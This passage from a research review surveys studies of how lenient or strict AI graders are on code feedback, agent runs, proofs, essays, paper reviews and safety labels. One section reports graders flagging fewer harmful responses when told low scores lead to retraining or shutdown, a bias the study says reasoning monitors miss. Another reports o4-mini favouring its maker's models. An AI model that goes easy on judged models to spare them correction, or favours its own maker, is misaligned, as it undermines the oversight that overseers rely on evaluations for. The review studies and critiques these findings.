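The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other grader, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. It was clearly better at telling valid comments from invalid ones, with a Youden's J of 0.37, against 0.21 for a grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. But it would have given a worse estimate of how many comments were valid. With 92.5% of comments valid, its rates imply a reported pass rate of about 81%, while the more lenient grader would report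 94.4%. The largest error by any single grader in the study was an underestimate of the share of valid comments from the model Qwen Coder Plus, 75.2% against the experts' 92.8%.

The graders also tended to miss the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all fourteen graders. If each grader had caught a quarter of them independently, that share would have been less than 2% (0.75 to the fourteenth power). Having more graders vote therefore helps less than one might hope.

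These results come from one task and from models released up to mid-2025. Graders also failed to return a usable verdict on 9.7% of comments, often because they garbled the comment they were judging. Jain and colleagues' repairs cut that share to 3.5%. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a TNR below 25%.

When graders judge whether a program meets its specification, however, they are often too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6% or 7% of faulty programs, but rejected 26% to 36% of the correct programs in one standard set. The difference from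 Jain and colleagues' results may be because these graders had to look for a bug in the program itself, while Jain's were given a program known to be wrong and had to find the fault in a plausible explanation of why.

### Runs by computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Each run produces a long record of screenshots, actions and written reasoning, from which a grader must decide whether the agent completed its task.

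For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models followed instructions that people had written and checked, and some runs took 100 steps. Three annotators read each run in full and independently judged it a success or a failure. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers reviewed it together and decided. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures, and the project took roughly 800 hours of human work.

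The annotators strictly counted an answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the computer, even if it was right. The graders' instructions contained the same rule, so it shouldn't make a grader that follows instructions look lenient. The graders saw less than the annotators did, with all the text but only the last five screenshots. This made little difference, since varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed a grader's accuracy by only two or three points.

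Sun and colleagues tested 27 graders. The table shows seven of them.

| Grader | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% |

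Sun and colleagues pooled the graders' errors and found three false acceptances for every false rejection, or about two for every one among the strongest graders. Their published rates for all 27 graders imply a ratio of more than four to one. On average, a grader accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones.

For the best graders, part of the imbalance comes from the mix of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted failed runs at only a slightly higher rate than it rejected successful ones, but there were more failed runs than successful ones. Its grades would have given a success rate of 45.6%, when the true rate was 43.2%. Grades from Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, would have given 73.6%. Both graders are lenient, but a developer could tolerate an error as small as Claude Opus 4.8's.

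Most of these graders err toward leniency, but Sun and colleagues name GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the minority that are strict. They also state that at least 48% of every grader's errors come from accepting an incomplete task. This can't be true of GPT-5.2, which by their own figures wrongly accepted about 45 runs and wrongly rejected about 119.

A smaller study found a grader with almost no overall bias. *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents that use phones, had people check 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 against detailed criteria. The main AI grader was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. On the same runs, a second automated grader was too lenient on 188 criteria and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the human annotators. A grader's design can therefore matter a good deal even when the agent and tasks stay the same.

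AI graders can do much worse in commercial use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI grader with human reviewers on deployed agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. The grader caught about a fifth of the defects, close to the rate Jain and colleagues found for programming feedback.

### Mathematical proofs

In early 2025, some AI graders were extremely lenient when marking proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven AI models make four attempts at each of the six problems in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for high-school students. Two experts marked every proof out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems. Three AI graders then marked the proofs using the experts' marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample evaluation.

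| Author of the proofs | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

Petrov and colleagues report that graders inflated scores by up to 22 times. That figure matches o3-mini's grading of its own proofs, which it gave 19.5 points and the experts gave 0.9. The multiple is so large mainly because the true score is close to zero, so signed bias is a fairer measure. On average, o3-mini was too generous by 14.1 points and Claude 3.7 by 12.9, each about a third of the scale. No grader in the medical or financial studies was nearly as generous.

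o3-mini also ranked the models wrongly. It put QwQ first and DeepSeek-R1 ninth, whereas the experts had ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and QwQ near the bottom. o4-mini was much closer to the experts, with an average bias of 4.8 points. However, it favoured proofs by models from its own maker, OpenAI. Petrov and colleagues estimate that it gave them 41.3% more points.

#### Partial credit

In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) examined which proofs a newer grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, overrated. It graded 90 of its own proofs of difficult Olympiad problems and 385 proofs by various models, taken from MathArena, a website that tests AI models on mathematics competitions. The grader saw no reference solution. On both sets, it tended to overrate proofs that deserved 0 to 4 points out of 7, giving credit for incomplete outlines. It was much more accurate on proofs that deserved 5 or more.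 Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that it would have done well if it had only needed to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones.

However, it was poor at assigning marks. On the MathArena proofs, its marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' marks but differed from them by an average of 2.3 points. Giving every proof the experts' average mark would have reduced that difference to 1.9 points.

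Asking for a pass or a fail, with no partial credit, doesn't prevent leniency in every grader. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, lenient graders such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted many proofs that experts had rejected, even under strict pass-or-fail instructions. The graders often identified a serious flaw in their written analysis of a proof and still passed it.

Something similar happens with computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues asked graders to rate how well the actions in each successful run matched the user's intent, and the graders gave almost every run the top rating. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average recall of 58.7% across the two levels that experts used, where guessing would give 50%. But giving partial credit doesn't always make graders lenient. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) found that recent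 models were sometimes too harsh on valid partial reasoning in a university exam.

#### Planted errors

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, whereas most studies of proof grading use whatever mistakes AI models happen to make. Each planted error, such as a gap in the logic or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold, should lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 proofs out of 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. Neither was noticeably more generous than the other.

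The table gives the signed bias of six AI graders, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Each grader marked every proof 16 times using instructions from MathArena, and only its most frequent mark for each proof counted.

| Grader | With solution and marking scheme | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.31 |
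| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| GPT-5 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −1.35 |

A grader that gave every proof full marks would have had a bias of about +3, so GPT-4o took off almost no marks, and Kimi-K2.5's bias was roughly 70% of that. With only 48 proofs, each bias has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's strictness in the first column is therefore only just distinguishable from no bias, but the leniency of Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is well outside the margin.

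In the second column, most graders became more lenient when they had a correct solution and a marking scheme, which is surprising because these should help a grader find mistakes. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the weaker graders go down the marking scheme and award most of the points on each line if the proof contains something that looks right. The design of the test may add to the leniency, because each proof is an altered copy of a correct solution, and a grader that compares the two will find that they mostly match. An AI model's own failed proof would probably resemble the correct solution much less, and the same graders might mark it more harshly.

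Removing the marking scheme does not solve the problem, because the graders then agreed less with the experts overall. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No grader's agreement with the experts reached 0.70 with the marking scheme or exceeded 0.53 without it. Several graders went from too generous to too harsh when it was removed, and were unreliable either way.

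### Accurate averages from inaccurate grades

One well-known result seems to contradict these findings. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also overrated weak proofs in Mahdavi and colleagues' study. They gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines, and had it mark 840 proofs by 14 AI systems. Its average mark for each system correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones.

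Such correlations are possible even if many of the individual marks are wrong. Suppose that a grader marks every proof one point too high and also misses by about 2 points at random, in either direction. Over 30 proofs, the random errors largely cancel, and the typical random error in a system's average mark falls to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The systems themselves differ by much more than that. On the basic problems, their average marks from the experts ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' would then be about

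1.6 / √(1.6² + 0.37²) = 0.97.

The extra point does not appear in this formula, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves a correlation unchanged. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the grader and the experts rank systems of very different ability similarly, but not that they give the same marks. On 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87, possibly because those systems were closer in ability, which makes the remaining noise matter more.

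Luong and colleagues also tested graders on 1,000 individual proofs that experts had marked. The graders sorted the proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect. The proofs were split roughly evenly among the categories, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best grader, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time. These graders had no reference solution or guidelines, so averaging does not fully explain the gap between the two results. Luong and colleagues recommend that people check individual marks, and they give examples of their proof grader missing a major logical error and marking down a correct but unusual proof.

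Leniency almost vanished when the grader only had to compare a final answer with a known correct one. Luong and colleagues built a second grader for this task, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones, so it was slightly strict if anything. The model's marks became generous when it had to judge how much an unfinished argument was worth, but it had no general tendency to accept answers.

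### Stronger graders and harder cases

Stronger models are usually less lenient than much weaker ones. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 31.0% of Sun and colleagues' failed runs, and GPT-5.5 accepted 12.2%. On the planted errors, GPT-4o's grades were three points too high and GPT-5's about one point too high. Reasoning before answering also seems to reduce leniency. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +2.08 on those proofs when it answered directly and +0.10 when it reasoned first.

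Among recent models, though, general ability is a poor guide to how leniently a model grades. Gemini 3 Pro was more lenient on the planted errors than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (+1.38 against +0.63), although the difference is not large for a sample of 48 proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted more failed runs than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Jain and colleagues found that models that people rate highly as chatbots could still be very bad at rejecting invalid comments.

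The best graders are often too expensive to use. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to grade the 1,019 runs once, and a training run may need millions of verdicts. Many developers will have to use cheaper graders, which do much worse on hard cases.

Sun and colleagues made a separate set of 284 hard runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. They deliberately raised the share of failures to about 70%, and many of these failures read like completed tasks. The table shows how the same seven graders did on this set.

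| Grader | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.5% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

The best accuracy was 69.7%, which a grader could get by calling every run a failure. Single annotators struggled with these runs too, so the result is less damning than it sounds. When three annotators split two to one, at most two of them can match the final verdict, so on those runs the average annotator was right no more than two thirds of the time. The best AI graders may be about as good on hard runs as one person working alone. The final verdicts were better because people discussed the runs.

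Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still made both kinds of error at similar rates on the hard runs. The other five graders' existing tendencies became stronger. GPT-4o accepted most of the failures, and GPT-5.2 rejected most of the successes. Their balanced accuracies were 53.9% and 53.8%, barely better than guessing. Strictness did not make GPT-5.2 better at telling successes from failures, and a developer who chose it to avoid leniency would mainly discard good runs.

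Even Claude Opus 4.8, whose two error rates were equal, would have graded 42% of the hard runs as successes when only 30% succeeded. The hard runs included more than twice as many failures as successes, so there were more chances to pass a failure than to fail a success. On the full set, the same grader overstated the success rate by just over two percentage points.

A grader's error rates therefore depend on what it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically and concludes that developers cannot, in general, apply error rates measured on one agent's runs to another agent. The risk is greatest when the new agent is better than the old one. If its remaining failures look more like successes, the grader will miss more of them, and the old error rates will make the grader seem more reliable than it is.

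## Comparisons in which AI graders are as strict as people or stricter

Some of the AI graders of clinical answers, proofs and computer-use runs discussed above were strict. Essay marking provides stronger evidence against the idea that AI graders are generally lenient, because large public collections of essays come with human scores, and several teams have had AI models mark the same essays.

### Student essays

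Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had ChatGPT and Meta's Llama mark essays from ASAP, a collection written by students in grades 7 to 10. Both models gave lower marks than the human raters, and ChatGPT was harsher than Llama.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters. On ASAP essays marked from 1 to 6, GPT-3.5's marks were by far the furthest from the human marks. They differed by an average of 56% of the scale's range, compared with 7% between the two human raters. On another set of ASAP essays, GPT-3.5 gave low marks more often than people did. However, on DREsS, a set of essays by undergraduates learning English, Llama 2 was lenient at most score levels, while Llama 3, Llama 4 and the GPT models tended to overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones.

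Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which people and models differed most. The models took marks off strong essays for slips in spelling and punctuation that the human raters had apparently let pass. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human mark. The models gave short essays with thin arguments higher marks than people did, often commenting that the essay had addressed the question. People may forgive small errors when the argument is good, but Mathew and colleagues concede that they can't test that with these collections.

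The most consistent evidence of strictness comes from *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* by Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026). They ran five open models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections, once with a short prompt and once with the full rubric. All 30 resulting biases were negative, meaning the models scored below human graders on average, by 0.05 to 1.57 points on scales that end at 5 or 6. The models were often harshest on grammar and conventions, which fits what Mathew and colleagues saw.

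Some newer models grade essays leniently, unlike the models behind the 30 negative results above. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open models mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, one of the collections that Kucia and colleagues used. Twelve models were strict and six were lenient, with biases from −0.49 to +0.28 on the six-point scale. Two models from the same family differed, with a bias of −0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rangel and Davalos conclude that reports of harshness or leniency describe particular models, not AI essay graders in general.

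Other AI essay graders have been clearly lenient. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a grader labelled "GPT-harsh" gave Estonian school-leavers an average of 18.2 out of 27, while human graders gave 13.95. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that two versions of ChatGPT usually gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays higher average marks than people did.

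#### Marks pulled towards the middle

Strict and lenient AI essay graders both avoid the ends of the scale. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 97% of the marks from the 18 models were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1, and 4.00 to essays that people had given a 6.

Because of this central tendency, the direction of the bias depends on the class being marked. If the models' average mark rises in a straight line between those two points, it matches the human marks at about 2.8. The human average in this sample was close to that, at 2.94, so small biases were to be expected. Kimi-K2.6 had a bias of −0.01, yet it pulled marks toward the middle as much as the other models did.

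Length accounts for part of the pattern. Human marks correlated with essay length at 0.73, but the typical model's marks did so at only 0.42. The typical model overrated the shortest fifth of the essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. This is the opposite of the preference for long text found in other AI graders. The human raters may be partly at fault for giving length too much weight, and Rangel and Davalos allow that models that give it less weight may follow the rubric more closely.

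### Rubric graders that make the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers a wider range of work. In it, three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. The table shows their signed bias, in levels, for criteria with three or more levels.

| Work graded | Levels | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
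|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 5 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| Whole dialogues | 3 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 5 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Replies in personal chat | 3 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 3 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Long answers to questions | 3 or 4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Replies in chat about facts | 3 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

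All three graders, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, were strict on six of the seven sets. Results on yes-or-no criteria were mixed. On a set of medical replies, Luna's acceptance rate was 13.8 percentage points lower than the physicians', while Gemini's nearly matched theirs. On chemistry answers, Luna and DeepSeek were slightly lenient and Gemini was strict.

The AI graders' strictness on learners' essays was mostly a constant downward shift. Luna gave the same level as the human label 14.1% of the time and Gemini 29.8%. Adding one level to every mark raised these figures to 46.8% and 59.6%. The two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. The AI graders ranked the essays reasonably well, and nearly all of their errors were marks that were too low.

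The study also tested whether graders make errors on the same items. It examined 84 confident errors by Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

Such close agreement could mean that the graders share a blind spot, or that the human label is wrong or rests on a convention nobody wrote into the criterion. The second explanation seems to fit some of the cases. One criterion asked whether a reply made good use of a fact supplied with the conversation. In 18 cases no fact was supplied, but the raters marked the criterion as met every time, while Jev rejected 16. In another case, raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD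 card needs no power supply, and every grader marked it down. These graders count as strict in the table, but marking these replies down was correct under the written criteria.

Crowdworkers provided those accuracy ratings and the ratings of dialogues and single turns, so the gaps on these sets are weak evidence that AI graders are strict. The gap on learners' essays is stronger evidence because trained raters scored the essays.

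### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer review is a less mechanical task. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) covers 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted a third as talks ("orals") and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. Three AI models reviewed each paper, with the decision removed, and rated it from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The table gives median ratings, with the human ratings averaged for each paper first.

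| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, and they were stricter on orals. Gemini was lenient on all three groups. On this scale, a 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. Gemini scored the typical rejected paper above the threshold and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8.

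The apparent strictness on orals may partly result from how those papers were chosen. Human ratings help decide which papers get a talk, so the orals will include some that happened to draw generous reviewers. A second human panel would probably have rated the orals a little lower too. Gemini's leniency is harder to explain this way, because it rated even the orals higher than the human reviewers did.

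### Safety graders that flag harmless text

A safety grader is strict if it flags more responses than experts would. Collot and colleagues described two safety graders. The one with the higher balanced accuracy flagged about 130 harmless responses, and it would have reported violations in about 19% of the responses when the true share was 8.3%. It was far too strict by that average, but it still missed nearly a quarter of the real violations.

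### The limits of expert labels

All these biases depend on the human marks as much as on the AI marks. Even after training, experts don't always give the same marks. The raters of the learners' essays agreed on the exact level only about half the time, though they were within one level of each other 98% of the time.

Disagreement between experts also makes AI graders look more drawn to the middle than they are. An essay that one person gave a 6 is more likely than most to have met a generous rater, so a second person would on average give it less. For ASAP 2.0, human raters' weighted kappa with each other was 0.745. If raters use the scale similarly, a second rater's marks would move by about 0.745 points for every point in the first rater's, and an essay with a 6 would average

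2.94 + 0.745 × (6 − 2.94) = 5.2.

The models gave such essays 4.00. Up to about two fifths of the gap could therefore come from noise in the human marks, and the same is true of essays with a 1. The rest is a real difference in how the models use the scale.

Human raters can also share a standard that the AI grader isn't given. The trained raters learned to judge essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, but the criterion given to the AI graders described the top level as "native-like facility". The AI graders were strictest on grammar, which Luna scored almost two levels too low. Luna scored cohesion only half a level too low, and the rubric for cohesion names specific features such as transitional words. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests the missing standard as one possible explanation for the strictness, but nobody has tested this by giving the graders sample essays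 for each level.

When a human rating is at the top of the scale, an AI grader can only disagree by scoring lower, so any disagreement counts as strictness. The same study used an identically worded criterion, on how engaging a reply is, for two sets of conversations. In personal chat, where 59% of human ratings were at the top level, four graders had biases between −0.73 and −1.03. In chat about facts, where 35% were, the biases were between −0.01 and −0.31. The human raters may also have judged each reply against others in the same set, which an AI grader that sees one conversation at a time cannot do.

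Rounding labels can also change how strict a grader appears. Nearly half of the labels for learners' essays fell midway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. This raised the average label, and so every grader's apparent strictness, by 0.23 levels. Perplexity's Decider had a bias of −0.46 with rounding up and almost exactly zero with rounding down.

Many studies don't give people and models the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers have used SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries together and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI graders rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and with different definitions of "fluency". A signed bias computed by comparing these AI ratings with the original human ones would mean very little.

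#### Separating a grader's bias from the experts'

The simplest remedy is to have several experts mark each item. If individual experts differ in generosity by about half a point, a comparison with one expert could easily be off by that much, while the average of five would typically be off by about 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) comes close to this design. In that study, 37 German teachers rated 20 essays, and each essay received an average of 5.45 ratings. Using several experts also shows the range of human leniency, so a developer can see whether the AI grader falls outside it. To study weak and strong work separately, researchers can sort the items by some of the experts' marks and measure the bias against the others', which removes the false pull towards the middle.

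Signed bias is much more informative when reported with rank agreement. A large bias with good rank agreement, as on the learners' essays, suggests that the grader ranks the work much as people do but applies a different standard. Poor rank agreement means the grader can't tell good work from bad, whether its scores average higher or lower than people's. Adding experts doesn't reveal an error that all of them miss, but researchers who plant errors, as Ospanov and colleagues did by altering proofs, know where the faults are. Such a test should also include sound work, since a grader that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect result. Planted errors test only whether the grader notices a fault, so experts still have to decide how many points to deduct for it.

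### What predicts the direction

In these studies, the quality of the work is the most consistent predictor of how lenient graders are. They are more generous, or less harsh, with weak work than with strong work, but they can still mark weak work too low. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the weakest learners' essays 0.59 levels too low and the strongest learners' essays 1.09 levels too low.

The choice of model matters about as much. Given the same essays and the same prompt, Rangel and Davalos's models differed by up to three quarters of a point. But a model that is lenient or strict on one task won't reliably be so on another. Gemini models were lenient in peer review and strict with learners' essays. The versions differed as well as the tasks, so a model's reputation for leniency can't replace a test on the work it will grade.

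Prompts clearly change the size of a bias, but it is less clear that they change its direction. Giving GPT-OSS 120B the full rubric for ASAP 2.0 cut its strictness from 1.47 points to 0.68, yet on DREsS the full rubric made all five of Kucia and colleagues' models stricter. The direction of the bias stayed the same in all 15 pairs of prompts. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B was 1.11 points too strict on ASAP 2.0 with Kucia and colleagues' rubric prompt but only 0.49 with Rangel and Davalos's, so the wording or settings around a rubric may also matter.

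Strictness also varies by task, although this evidence is harder to interpret because the models, raters and work usually change along with the task. AI graders were often strict when they could find a visible flaw, such as a misspelling or a suspected bug, and more often lenient when they had to find the fault in a plausible explanation or an incomplete proof.

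## Experiments on what makes a grader lenient

To find out what makes a grader lenient, some researchers have had a grader judge the same output twice, changing only one thing between judgments, such as a sentence in the instructions or the order of the rubric.

Such a change can make the grader more lenient, stricter, or just less consistent. The share of verdicts that change doesn't distinguish between these effects, and some verdicts can change even when the grader is left as it was. When Sun and colleagues reran the same graders on the same computer-use runs, with some randomness in how the graders generated text, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed.

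### Telling the grader what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders go easier on a model when its future depends on the verdict. They collected 1,520 responses and had three graders label each one safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the instructions a model receives before its task). The baseline prompt was just "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a short notice that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

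Some responses were safe answers or refusals, and some were overtly harmful. Others were subtly harmful, such as one that accurately explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice. The table shows the share of harmful responses to HarmBench requests that each grader flagged as unsafe. HarmBench is a standard set of requests for testing chatbots' safety.

| Grader | Responses | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
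|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Subtly harmful | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Subtly harmful | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Subtly harmful | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Overtly harmful | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Overtly harmful | 73.5% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Overtly harmful | 86.7% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 81.3% |

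DeepSeek-R1 had the largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when the notice mentioned deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected that notice to make graders stricter, since a bad model would then reach millions of people.

Their main evidence is a count over 72 combinations of grader, kind of response, notice and set of requests. They report that 58 showed no change or more leniency, but their detailed results give 56, with more leniency in 46 and no change in 10. The other 16 showed less leniency. Counting ties as lenient makes the result look stronger, especially as six of the ten were refusals that Qwen never flagged under any prompt. Without the ties, 46 against 16 is still far from an even split. But the combinations aren't independent, because each baseline figure is used in three comparisons.

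A bigger weakness is that the effect depends heavily on the requests. On HarmBench, the flagging rate fell 30 times and rose 3 times, with an average change of −2.7 percentage points. On the second set, WildGuard, it fell 16 times and rose 13 times, with an average change of about −0.5 points. DeepSeek-V3 accounted for 10 of those 16 falls, while Qwen flagged slightly more responses on average with a notice than without one. Gupta and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the leniency as consistent across all three graders.

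The experiment also lacks a neutral notice of similar length for comparison. The baseline prompt had no added text, so any paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have the same effect, regardless of what it says about the stakes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made the models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation looks important. However, the deployment notice lowered the flagging rate when it should have raised it, which fits the first explanation at least as well.

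Not every drop in the flagging rate was a mistake. Qwen flagged 10.0% of HarmBench's safe answers without a notice and 7.3% with one, which is an improvement. The subtly harmful answers are ambiguous by design, so a lower rate on them shows that the grader's behavior changed, but not that its judgments got worse. The drops on overtly harmful answers are more clearly errors, but they are small. Qwen missed six more of these 150 answers with the shutdown notice than without it.

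DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its reasoning passages for words about the consequences, found none, and concluded that nobody could detect the bias by monitoring the reasoning. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The list also included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should turn up by chance somewhere in thousands of passages about harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero raises doubt about whether the search worked. Reading a few hundred of the passages would show whether it did.

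All three graders are open-weight models and none is recent, so the experiment is weak evidence that graders in general protect the models they judge. It is still a good reason to keep information about consequences out of grading prompts, since leaving it out has no downside.

### Telling the grader the answer

A false hint about the verdict itself has a much larger effect, and it more often makes graders too strict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four graders that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. Automatic checks supplied the true result of each task. After each grader gave its verdict, they ran it again with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite conclusion.

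The false sentence overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. In one case, the grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as instructed, but still marked the run as a failure. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. False claims of success overturned more only on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

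Brown and colleagues included the kind of control that the stakes experiment lacks. In a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length. Notes influenced the grader when they made a claim. The effect was larger when the note said "definitely" rather than "might", when it named a domain expert rather than another AI grader, and when it stated that an error was present rather than asking the grader to check for one.

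Real grading prompts often contain such claims, for example a label from a cheaper model that screened the run first. If the first model is lenient, a second grader that sees its label is likely to be more lenient too. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had "only skimmed" the run led the grader to reverse roughly one in ten correct verdicts.

### The agent's own account

Records of computer-use agents include the agent's own descriptions of what it is doing, which give graders a hint. Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of these records to find out what the graders relied on.

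| Change to the record | Verdicts changed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All text on the agent's reasoning and actions removed | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| Different number or choice of screenshots | 5–7% | Under half a point |

Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than rerunning the grader did, so the altered verdicts may just be noise. The graders still saw some screenshots each time, so the result doesn't show that they could grade without any. Removing the text had a much larger effect than noise can explain.

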